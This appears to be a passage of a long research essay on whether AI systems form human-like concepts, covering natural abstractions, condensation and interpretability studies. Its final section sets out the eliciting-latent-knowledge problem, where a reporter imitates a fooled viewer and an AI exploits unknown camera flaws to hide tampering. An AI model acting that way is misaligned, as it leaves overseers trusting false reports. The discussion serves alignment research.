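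People seem to use both kinds of model for one another. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested when people expect others to plan and when they expect them to act from habit. They describe habits as a table of stored values that is quick to use, and planning as a search that takes more computation but can adapt to change. In an older experiment they cite, rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing the lever, but rats with extensive training kept pressing it.

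In their first experiment, 264 adults watched someone take the shortest route home either twice or eight times. A new shortcut then opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the person would take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. Most people therefore expected the person to plan, even after watching repeated trips. They may have overestimated how much people plan, since earlier research found that most people overlooked half the new shortcuts in a virtual maze after nine repetitions.

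Another 51 people considered a commuter who might have formed a habit. The more days he had taken his old route, the more likely they thought he was to stick to it, though their estimates levelled off at about 50%. The estimates hardly rose among 33 others whose instructions didn't mention habits. This suggests that people don't always think of habits unprompted, at least when they predict routes.

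Participants expected habitual behaviour much more often in a story about a man starting a new job. A colleague warns him that his office doorknob will jam if he turns it anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise. In another experiment, where his doorknobs at home turned anticlockwise, the average was 33 if he was in a hurry and 64 if he hesitated first. Participants also expected more mistakes if he had a lot on his mind.

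These experiments varied how much time the person in the story had, not how much the participants had. They show that people expect someone in a hurry to rely on habit, but not that people predict others' behaviour from habit when they are in a hurry themselves. The plans were also easy to work out, since participants only had to compare two routes or remember a warning. Even a predictor with little time can treat someone as a planner when the plan is that simple.

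### Stored habits and occasional planning

A tight time limit favours a model that uses scripts and stored habits for routine behaviour and planning for changes. Suppose a new wall changes the robot's best move in 100 cells. Correcting the habit table takes about 12 bits per cell, or 1,200 bits, and the predictor first has to see what the robot does in those cells. A planner given the new map needs no extra bits, only another 10,000 steps. If the map changes once every 1,000 moves and the one-time planner searches again after each change, the extra searches average ten steps per move.

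Whether an agent model is the better choice depends on how familiar the situation is and how hard the planning is. If a commuter's usual road closes, his old route no longer predicts where he will drive, but someone who knows where he works can quickly find his likely detour on a map. In a crowded station, planning for every passenger would take far too long, and assuming that people keep walking towards the exit is good enough. The planner would usually still score better under Levin's time penalty, as it does in the grid example, unless a script were nearly as short and accurate.

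A prior that counts computing time is therefore less likely to favour modelling agents as planners than modelling them as persistent objects. A model made only of scripts can track each person's location, what she is carrying and which part of her routine she has reached, without a variable for what she wants.

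## What reasons are there to expect the same concepts as ours, or different ones?

A limit on computing time can favour coarse variables such as gliders, organisms and habits. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system would settle on the same ones people use.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks other learners would largely arrive at the same concepts as ours. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, some compact summaries of the world are so useful that a wide variety of learners will end up using them. His argument starts from the premise that little of the detail in one place makes any difference far away. A listener across the room can tell the pitch and loudness of a piano string, but can't work out from the sound where each atom in the string was. Any listener at that distance, whether a person, a dog or a machine, can therefore use only the pitch and loudness.

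Language gives the hypothesis some support. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples. Those examples would also fit many strange meanings, so babies must already have a short list of candidates. But babies and adults have similar brains as well as a shared world, and either could explain why their concepts match. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an online essay that argues against the hypothesis, attributes almost all such agreement to similarities between the learners.

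### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell turn the idea into mathematics. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

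Temperature is approximately natural for two separate regions of gas in a sealed container. Measuring either region gives almost exactly the same temperature, and someone who knows that temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other.

Suppose that Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Bob's latent determines Alice's, because Bob's accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Alice's latent. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept in different notation.

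Alice needs redundancy if she wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of any latent Bob might choose. Bob could choose X₁ itself or X₂ itself, since either one trivially satisfies mediation. So X₁ alone must determine her latent, and so must X₂ alone.

Real variables usually meet these conditions only approximately. Suppose that Bob's latent falls short of mediation by ε_m bits, and that each part alone leaves at most ε_r bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Bob's latent then leaves at most

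ε_m + 2ε_r

bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Bob's latent is the bias, and Alice's is the side that came up more often in the first batch. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_m is zero. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Most of that uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. A batch shows the bias to within about three percentage points, so the majority is in serious doubt only for the roughly 6% of coins that are this close to fair. By the formula, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent.

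Translation in the other direction fails. If Alice knows only that most flips in the first batch were heads, there could have been 501 heads or 1,000, so she can't work out the bias. Her latent satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because the two batches share about four bits of information and the majority accounts for at most one of them.

### Translations that take too long

The theorem doesn't account for computing time. If Bob's latent determines Alice's, then a function from one to the other exists, but it may take far too long to compute. Suppose two screens show the same product of two 1,000-digit primes. Bob's latent is the product and Alice's is the pair of primes. Both latents are natural. Alice can translate hers into Bob's with a single multiplication, but Bob would have to factor a 2,000-digit number to translate his into Alice's.

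Learners with different amounts of time may also make different predictions, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the screens show different stretches of a pseudorandom generator's output. A learner with unlimited time can recover the seed from either screen, so the seed is a natural latent. To a learner with little time, the output looks like coin tosses, so its model treats the two screens as unrelated and has no variable for the seed.

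Wentworth connects his hypothesis to computing time only informally. In a comment on *Abstractions are not Natural*, he accepts that a highly capable system could do without natural abstractions, but he expects it would then need far more resources, perhaps exponentially more computation (to run a full quantum simulation, for example) or exponentially more training. This argument resembles the case for macro-level models under a strict limit on computing time. It gives good reason to expect shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that the most efficient shortcuts are the natural abstractions.

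The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Two neighbouring rooms usually have nearly the same temperature, so this shared temperature is roughly a natural latent. But an engineer could record the same readings as an average and a difference. If the difference is a small random amount that carries no information about the average, the shared temperature is not a natural latent for these two numbers.

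A defender of the hypothesis can reply that rooms are a less arbitrary division than averages and differences, because physical influences pass from each place to its neighbours. This seems right in many cases, but physicists also find it useful to combine distant parts, for example when they describe a planet and its moon by their centre of mass and separation.

### Different amounts of computing time

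A time limit gives a learner a reason to use some set of high-level concepts, but it doesn't determine which set. In the earlier film example, a limit of 2^40 steps rules out the exact simulation. It allows both a model of people and furniture that runs for 2^30 steps and a model in completely unfamiliar terms that runs for 2^39. The choice between them depends on their lengths and errors, and on which of them the learner can find.

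A faster learner may not need the shortcuts that people use. In noughts and crosses, people look for forks, moves that threaten to complete two lines at once. A computer can check all 255,168 possible games in well under a second, so it can play perfectly without any concept of a fork. Similarly, human weather forecasters think in terms of fronts, the boundaries between masses of warm and cold air. A conventional computer model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and updates the wind, temperature and humidity in each. The model doesn't need a variable for a front, because the computer is fast enough to work with the boxes.

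The best reply is that the boxes are themselves coarse. No computer can track every molecule in the atmosphere, so the weather model needs temperature as much as people do. Wentworth also expects more capable systems to use more of the natural abstractions, while narrower or weaker systems use different subsets of them. On this view, a fast general learner would keep human concepts and add new ones. The weather model doesn't refute this, because its task is narrow, but it does show that a system can be much better than people at predicting something without using one of their main concepts for it.

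### Different senses and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first forms a concept of blue. Wentworth replies that learners with different senses can still converge on the same concepts, but must be more capable to do so. People can't see infrared light, microwaves or radio waves, yet they now have useful concepts for all three. But they needed a reason to look for them as well as the ability to find them. A system that learns only to predict black-and-white footage has no reason to infer an object's colour unless doing so helps to predict a later frame.

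Goals can have a similar effect. The essay describes a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white, in which the player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, and the other for a white outer rim and a black centre. According to the essay, if both have to use short programs, the first should develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre". One reader replies that if the two players shared a board, each would have to predict the other's moves, and so would need the other's concepts too.

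Wentworth accepts that it would count against his hypothesis if learners with different goals failed to converge on the same concepts, but only if their goals required fairly general abilities. A game with 36 squares doesn't require such abilities, so it is a weak counterexample. This condition also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since its defenders can always say that a learner with unfamiliar concepts isn't general enough.

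The essay uses honeybees to distinguish being able to learn a concept from actually using it. Bees dance to tell one another where to find nectar. People can understand the dances, but only because researchers who wanted to know what they meant spent years studying them. Similarly, an AI system might be able to learn a human concept but never have a reason to.

### Different hardware

A person recognises a friend's face in a fraction of a second but takes minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers. An ordinary computer multiplies the numbers in nanoseconds but needs millions of operations to recognise the face. Concepts that rely on recognising shapes are therefore quick for people to use, while a computer might do better with variables it can combine by arithmetic.

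The choice of programming language causes a similar problem when a prior measures length. Suppose that in one language a model in human terms takes 160,000 bits in total and an unfamiliar model takes 161,000. If changing the language can raise or lower each total by up to 100,000 bits, it can easily reverse the models' order. *Research Agenda* replies that an interpreter adds a fixed number of bits, which is a tiny fraction of the total for a large enough model. But the ranking of two models depends on the difference between their totals, which may be much smaller than the number of bits the interpreter adds.

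More data can settle the ranking only if one model predicts better. If the human model saves one bit for every second of film, it will be ahead in both languages within about two and a half days of film.

A hard time budget makes the hardware matter more, because an interpreter slows down every step and might push a model over the limit.

### Near-ties

Even learners with the same senses, goals and hardware could end up with different sets of concepts if several sets score almost equally well. Suppose a program predicts house prices by dividing a city into 20 neighbourhoods. Moving one boundary by a street hardly changes the program's length or its errors. A simplicity prior would still favour the best map by 1,024 to 1 if it scored ten bits better than the next best. But a practical learner can try only a tiny fraction of the possible maps, so it will probably keep the first good one it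 finds.

These differences hardly matter if translation is easy. Wentworth expects it to be, because he thinks the natural abstractions in any environment form a discrete set rather than a continuum. The theorem gives this view some support, since two approximately natural latents approximately determine each other. The neighbourhoods fit it less well, because they merge gradually into one another.

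Models that make the same predictions can differ in their internal structure. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) treats a world model as a machine with hidden states. At each step the machine receives an action, changes state and gives an observation, possibly at random. One two-state machine alternates between outputting 0 and 1 while the user chooses "continue", and pauses when the user chooses "stay". A four-state machine can behave in exactly the same way, and merging its states in pairs turns it into the two-state machine.

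In this example, a map between the states preserves the structure of the model. Cifuentes proves that, for some other simple patterns of behaviour, there are machines that behave identically but have no such map between them, even an approximate one. Two learners could therefore agree on every prediction even if their concepts don't correspond in any straightforward way.

Cifuentes also proves that learners do agree when they are restricted to certain kinds of model. In one kind, the current state, action and observation determine the next state. The smallest such model is unique, and its states are the causal states described earlier. Another kind represents states as vectors and allows negative "probabilities". For both kinds, if learners make slightly different predictions, their smallest models still map approximately onto a common one, although one of the proofs needs extra conditions.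 But "smallest" here means having the fewest states or dimensions, and a learner that has to save time might do better with a larger model.

### Concepts for communication and values

Human concepts have uses besides prediction. A weed is a plant that grows where someone doesn't want it, so nothing about the plant alone makes it a weed. In many countries, people legally become adults on their 18th birthday. They change little that day, but courts and shops need a line everyone can apply. A prior that counts only program length, errors and computing time doesn't favour a concept for being easy to teach or for marking something people care about.

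A good reply is that people act on these concepts, so a system that predicts people has to learn them. A model of a garden needs something like the concept of a weed to predict which plants the gardener will pull up. A model of alcohol sales needs the legal drinking age.

How accurately a system learns such a concept depends on how much the concept affects the data. Suppose that a model of court verdicts wrongly predicts the verdict for one unusual kind of killing, which comes up in one trial in 10,000, and that each mistake takes 15 bits to correct. Over 100,000 trials, the corrections take about 150 bits. If a more accurate concept of murder takes 200 extra bits to write down, the less accurate concept gives a shorter total description, even if the difference matters greatly to the people on trial.

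Some important distinctions don't affect the data at all. In the automated vault from the first section, the owner cares mostly about whether the diamond is real, but a perfect fake looks the same on camera. A model that only predicts the footage saves no bits by distinguishing the two, unless the distinction helps it predict something else the camera will record.

### Asking for legible structure directly

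Designers could build readability into a cost function instead of hoping that it leads to readable concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation partly does this by counting the information that a system retrieves to answer questions, but not the information it stores. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a label that matches any of them. The cost function measures the total amount of text in those notebooks.

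One of Demski's examples has notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. Suppose the equations take 300 pages and each subject needs another 200. The table shows how many pages the clerk has to fetch.

| Arrangement | Question on one subject | Questions on both |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 700 | 700 |
| Two notebooks, each with the equations | 500 | 1,000 |
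| Three notebooks, with the equations in their own | 500 | 700 |

A simplicity prior that counts retrieval time favours storing each shared idea in a separate place. Ordinary compression minimises only the total length, so it doesn't favour this separation.

Eisenstat proved that if two sets of latent variables both come close to minimising the information retrieved to answer questions, their concepts approximately correspond. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. It illustrates the theory with 36 points in four clusters, arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can describe the whole set efficiently, but it may have to retrieve most of the points to answer a question about a few. A model with variables for the centres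 and shapes of the clusters does much better on small sets, because even a single point gives a fairly good estimate of its cluster's centre.

However, Demski says that condensation "completely ignores computational cost", so the clerk's thinking time isn't counted. A notebook containing the laws of physics and the early state of the universe could help to answer an enormous range of questions, as long as the clerk had time to run the simulation. Demski also notes that some data have no arrangement that comes close to the ideal cost. Where one does exist, the theorem applies only to learners that face the same questions, so learners that want to predict different things could still form different concepts.

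Modular induction, which researchers tried to formalise in 2025, limits the size of each part of the model. In one version, the model is a stack of short functions, each of which can call the ones below it. A function that describes a street could call one for houses, which could call one for windows. The preferred model has the smallest total length, counting both the functions and the inputs they need to reproduce the data, but no function may exceed a fixed length. Without that limit, a single tangled program would usually have the smallest total, because its parts can share code freely.

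The limit has a loophole, because a short function could be an interpreter for a programming language and take a tangled program of any length as its input. Interpreters can be tiny. Even rule 110, a cellular automaton rule specified by eight bits, can carry out any computation. Limiting the length of the inputs would close the loophole, but it would also exclude accurate descriptions of complicated things that don't divide into simpler parts.

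Epiplexity excludes interpreters by requiring a model to compute probabilities within a time budget. This requirement might also favour concepts like ours, but small functions could still describe parts of the world that people don't recognise.

*Research Agenda* proposes measuring length in Python to keep the parts recognisable. It argues that a readable model should exist because people understand complicated things in simple steps. For example, they think of a body as organs made of cells, and of an economy as firms and other actors. The essay presents this as evidence that the world itself has such a structure. Human success is some evidence of this, but people may only have found the parts of the world that suit a small working memory. According to the essay, even if the plan works, reading the result will be like understanding a vast codebase and learning new physics from a textbook.

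A learner would also have to find the readable parts. It needs to know what a glider is to recognise one wherever it appears on the board, but it can't learn this without many examples of gliders. *Research Agenda* proposes collecting suitable examples automatically, but in September 2025 it contained only preliminary ideas for how to do so.

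## What concepts do trained systems form in practice?

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a trained system learns human concepts, because a system can predict them without learning Newton's law of gravity. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun and r is the distance between them.

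In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems that were not in the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's gravitational force. They trained it further to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, although a network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples.

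Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force in a much larger set of solar systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. The program found a different, incorrect formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time. They conclude that the network relies on many separate rules of thumb.

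A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network might not have been able to infer that mass from positions alone. The researchers allowed for this by including two force readings from every test system in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

### Forces or ellipses

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin had an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It only partly succeeded. The best linear formula for turning the codes back into positions accounted for 86% of the variation, and a network with such imprecise positions can't calculate distances accurately enough to work out forces.

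Liu and colleagues gave their own networks exact coordinates and simplified the data to one planet orbiting a fixed sun. They added noise to the positions during training so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. They varied how many past positions each network could see, and measured how well a linear formula could compute two kinds of variable that humans use from the network's internal activity.

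| Past positions visible | Variation in force recovered | Variation in the ellipse's shape and direction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

A planet's last two positions show where it is and roughly how fast it is moving. To predict the next position, the network also needs the acceleration, which comes from the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and follow the curve. The ellipse-fitting networks predicted better, because noise in any one position matters less when there are many positions. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's concepts over Newton's.

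This is the clearest evidence so far that limiting a network's resources can change which concepts it forms. But the experiment limited how much of the past the network could access, which also reduces computation, and it doesn't separate the two effects. Both outcomes were also human concepts, and the researchers could find only the variables they had thought to look for. Even if a formula recovers a variable, the network may not use it.

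### Variables from video

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find variables, without knowing them in advance, from videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, but two numbers, the angle and angular velocity, are enough to describe a swinging pendulum.

They first trained a network to predict the next frames, which gave each moment of the video an internal description of up to 8,192 numbers. These descriptions are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, but they lie on a surface with far fewer. Doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours on a two-dimensional surface, and about 16 times as many on a four-dimensional one. The researchers used this growth to estimate correctly that a single pendulum needs two variables,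 a double pendulum four, and a double pendulum with an elastic arm six. They rounded to even numbers because positions and velocities come in pairs. A second network then compressed each description into that many numbers.

The resulting variables contained much of the same information as angles and velocities, but were different quantities. Chen and colleagues trained a small network on labelled examples to convert them into angles and velocities. For the single pendulum, the network's errors were about 6 degrees for the angle and 43 degrees per second for the angular velocity. For the double pendulum, the errors were about 10 degrees for each arm's angle and 90 to 130 degrees per second for the angular velocities.

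Training a network only to predict doesn't favour the variables people use. For a double pendulum, the sum and difference of the two angles predict the motion as well as the angles themselves, and so do countless more complicated combinations. A flame has no textbook variables to translate the network's variables into, and the researchers left interpreting such cases to future work.

Later systems impose more requirements on the variables. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, a 2024 follow-up, requires them to change smoothly over time, which makes them easier to analyse. *LyTimeT* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses correlations to select the most physically meaningful learned variables. Selecting variables this way makes the result easier to understand, but it can't show that a network would have learned the variables humans use without that help.

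### Othello and chess

Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. The move to which each network assigned the highest probability was legal at least about 90% of the time. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

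The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. They seem to have learned a coarse-graining of the board that suits their task, since predicting the next move mostly requires knowing which moves are legal. This coarse-graining is much less useful for other questions, such as who has more discs, and networks that more reliably distinguished between boards did better when the researchers trained them on such questions. A person would probably think of the whole board, but people use the board for more than listing legal moves. The mismatch between the networks' concepts and ours may therefore come from the narrow task and not from a shortage of computing time.

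AlphaZero is a stronger test of whether a learner can reach human concepts, because it learned chess without seeing any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each position. They represented each concept as a weighted sum of these numbers that is higher when the concept is present. They first tested this on concepts that people had already labelled. The sums ordered new positions correctly 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts used by the chess program Stockfish.

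AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from people. Some come directly from the rules, which define the pieces and squares, so finding them is unsurprising. Strategic themes are better evidence that AlphaZero and people share concepts, because the rules don't mention them.

To find unfamiliar concepts, the researchers took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. They looked for weighted sums that stayed higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it rejected. Each candidate then had to pass two tests:

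- Example positions had to teach an earlier version of the network to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- The candidate had to be easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on some of the concepts that passed, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores below are converted from percentages.

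| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Altogether, the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. No comparison group studied other positions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second round.

One of the concepts involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square and missed the chance to create this weakness. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

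Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant. People learn rules such as getting the king to safety early, while AlphaZero will leave its king exposed if it gains enough elsewhere. On this account, AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are largely new combinations of familiar ones. For example, provoking a pawn move is an old idea, but combining it with a slow, strategic queen sacrifice may be new.

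The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is like this, because its search was limited to concepts that were both new and teachable. Concepts that can't be expressed as a weighted sum would not have appeared. At least one of the chosen concepts seems to have been hard to learn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on that concept before the lesson, but missed the move in another puzzle on it afterwards.

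### Similarity between everyday objects

The best-known evidence that AI systems share human concepts comes from a test in which people pick the odd one out of three objects. The answers show which similarities people notice. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table. If the third object is wine, the milk may go with the wine, since both are drinks.

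In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million such answers from AI models, covering 1,854 objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5, which worked with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handled images. Both are now long out of date. The researchers scored each object on 66 dimensions, chosen so that the scores predicted the models' answers.

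Most of the dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related". *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 similar dimensions behind human judgements, including "food-related", "tools or elongated" and "red". The models' dimensions also corresponded closely to activity in parts of the human brain that respond especially to faces or places. Du and colleagues describe the models' concepts as fundamentally similar to ours but not identical. Xinhua (2025) reported that the models trained on images as well as text matched people's choices better.

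However, these models learned from human language and images. A writer who mentions tomatoes among other foods has already classified them, and photographers usually centre their pictures on objects that people care about. A model could pass the test by learning our classifications, even if it would never have formed them from raw measurements. The results therefore show that models can learn human concepts from human data, but they are much weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

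*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that concepts learned only by predicting text can predict human judgements and correspond to brain activity. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. Both models were close to people on qualities such as emotion, but not on those that depend on the senses or movement. GPT-4 did better, which the study links to its training on images. We would expect this pattern if the models were picking up our concepts from whatever human material they had.

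Image models also become more human-like when researchers train them on human judgements. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports that this raised their scores on the odd-one-out test by between 21% and 74% of the original score. Guessing is right 33% of the time, and even a perfect predictor would be right only about 67% of the time because people disagree with one another. The model that improved most therefore can't have started above about 38%, so learning to process images didn't by itself give it a human sense of similarity.

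### World models written as code

Some systems write their world models as computer programs, which makes their concepts much easier to inspect. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) describes a system that learns how Atari games work. A language model writes hundreds of short Python programs from a record of less than a minute of play. One program might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed.

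The system combines these predictions by multiplying them:

p(next state) ∝ Π pᵢ(next state)^wᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the prediction of program i and wᵢ is its weight. A program with a weight of zero has no effect. The system chooses the weights that best fit the recorded play and deletes programs whose weights are too low.

In the game Montezuma's Revenge, this was the only method tested that collected the first key, which it did in five of nine attempts. A standard neural-network method scored nothing after 20 million steps of practice. The system also collected the key in four of nine attempts at a rearranged version of the game. It did worse at Pong, losing by about 12 points on average, while the neural-network method won by 17 after 20 million steps of practice.

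The designers supplied most of the basic vocabulary. Before learning began, a separate program converted every frame into a list of objects, each with a category, an outline box and a velocity. This program was unreliable, so the researchers corrected it by hand for each game. For that reason, they tested only two games and their variants. The language model proposed the rules. It had learned from human text and code, so it may already have known how ladders and skulls usually behave in games. The system's own experience determined which rules to keep and how much weight to give them.

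*PoE-World* therefore shows that a model made of objects can be useful and can adapt to new arrangements, but not that a learner starting from pixels would discover the objects. The system also didn't penalise long or slow programs. Its model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines, or about 120 kilobytes assuming 30 characters a line, while game cartridges for the same console usually held 8 kilobytes or less. As with the catalogue of gliders, the object-based description is probably longer than the program that generated the data.

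### Did anyone vary the computing time?

All these systems had limited resources, but the limits differed, and few researchers varied them while measuring similarity to human concepts.

| Study | Main limits | Varied while comparing with human concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Computation per prediction, model size, training | No, though they compared types of network |
| Liu and colleagues | Past positions visible, model size, training data | Yes, but not computing time by itself |
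| Chen and colleagues | Number of variables | Only in part |
| Schut and colleagues | Computation per position, length of search, training | No |
| Du and colleagues | Computation per word, model size, training | No, though they compared different models |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | Amount of play, planning time | No |

Chen and colleagues compared their smallest sets of variables with descriptions of 64 and 8,192 numbers. But they first used a cruder method to shrink the longer descriptions to the same size as those sets, so the comparison doesn't show that a network with room for fewer numbers forms variables more like those humans use.

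In a simpler problem with a point moving back and forth, Liu and colleagues varied the network's width and the amount of data. They measured how well the network's codes for the bins preserved the order of positions. Doubling the data cut the unexplained variation by more than half, while widening the codes beyond about eight numbers made little difference. Here the human concept depended more on the amount of data than on the network's size.

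In the largest comparison of model sizes, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 models with 100 million to 42 billion weights. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third, then compared the resulting map of similarities with a human one. In most such models, the computation per word grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so size is also a rough measure of computing time per prediction.

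Larger models and models with more layers were more human-like (correlations of 0.45 and 0.41, respectively). We would expect the opposite if tighter limits on computation made concepts more human-like. However, size had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for other differences between the models. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of good responses to requests. This tuning could add more human influence, or it could just make models better at answering the test questions.

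Larger systems aren't always more human-like. Studdiford and colleagues found that fastText, a much smaller system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, did notably well, and that some open models were more human-like than GPT-5.4. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* found that many recent models with 8 to 14 billion weights were closer to people than the larger GPT-3.5. But the models in these studies differed in their training data and in many other ways, and all had learned from human text.

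None of these studies measured similarity to human concepts while varying only the computing time per prediction. The rule 54 experiment varied computation but didn't check whether the networks represented gliders. Researchers could test this by training networks on data that people didn't write or select, such as planetary orbits, and changing only how much computation each prediction may use. They could let every network see 100 past positions, vary the number of layers, train each network until it stopped improving, and then look inside it for representations of forces and ellipses. They would also need to change those representations to check that the network's predictions changed accordingly.

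The test could distinguish between two explanations for human-like concepts. If limited computing time pushes learners towards these concepts, networks' concepts should become more human-like as the limit tightens, at least until the networks can no longer predict well. Wentworth expects more capable systems to share more of our concepts. If he is right, the similarity should increase as the limit loosens.

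## Would a time penalty help people read out what an AI system knows?

The owner of the automated vault in the first section wants to know whether the diamond is there, whatever the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues consider training a second system, a reporter, to answer such questions in ordinary language. Its input is the internal variables of the predictor, the model that forecasts the footage.

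The owner can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so people can follow what it does and any tampering is obvious. The owner hopes the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI does things people can't follow.

Two very different reporters could do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and converts them into an answer. If the predictor has worked out that a thief will take the diamond, the translator answers that it is gone.
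- The human imitator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe. If a doctored camera shows the diamond in place, the imitator answers that it is there.

The imitator and the translator disagree only when a person would be fooled, and the owner can't label those cases correctly. Mistakes in the labels also make training favour the imitator, because it reproduces them and the translator doesn't.

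The owner could get better labels by asking someone to operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 known flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. A viewer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 will miss the tampering, and so will a reporter that imitates this viewer. But a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks all 100 flaws still gets every training question right. It fails only later, when the AI exploits a flaw that nobody knows about.

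Since both reporters can fit the training data, Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that favours the translator. They first consider penalising length, because the imitator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. However, if the predictor's variables are unfamiliar, there is no limit on how long those definitions could be, so Christiano and colleagues next consider penalising computing time.

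### Using work already done

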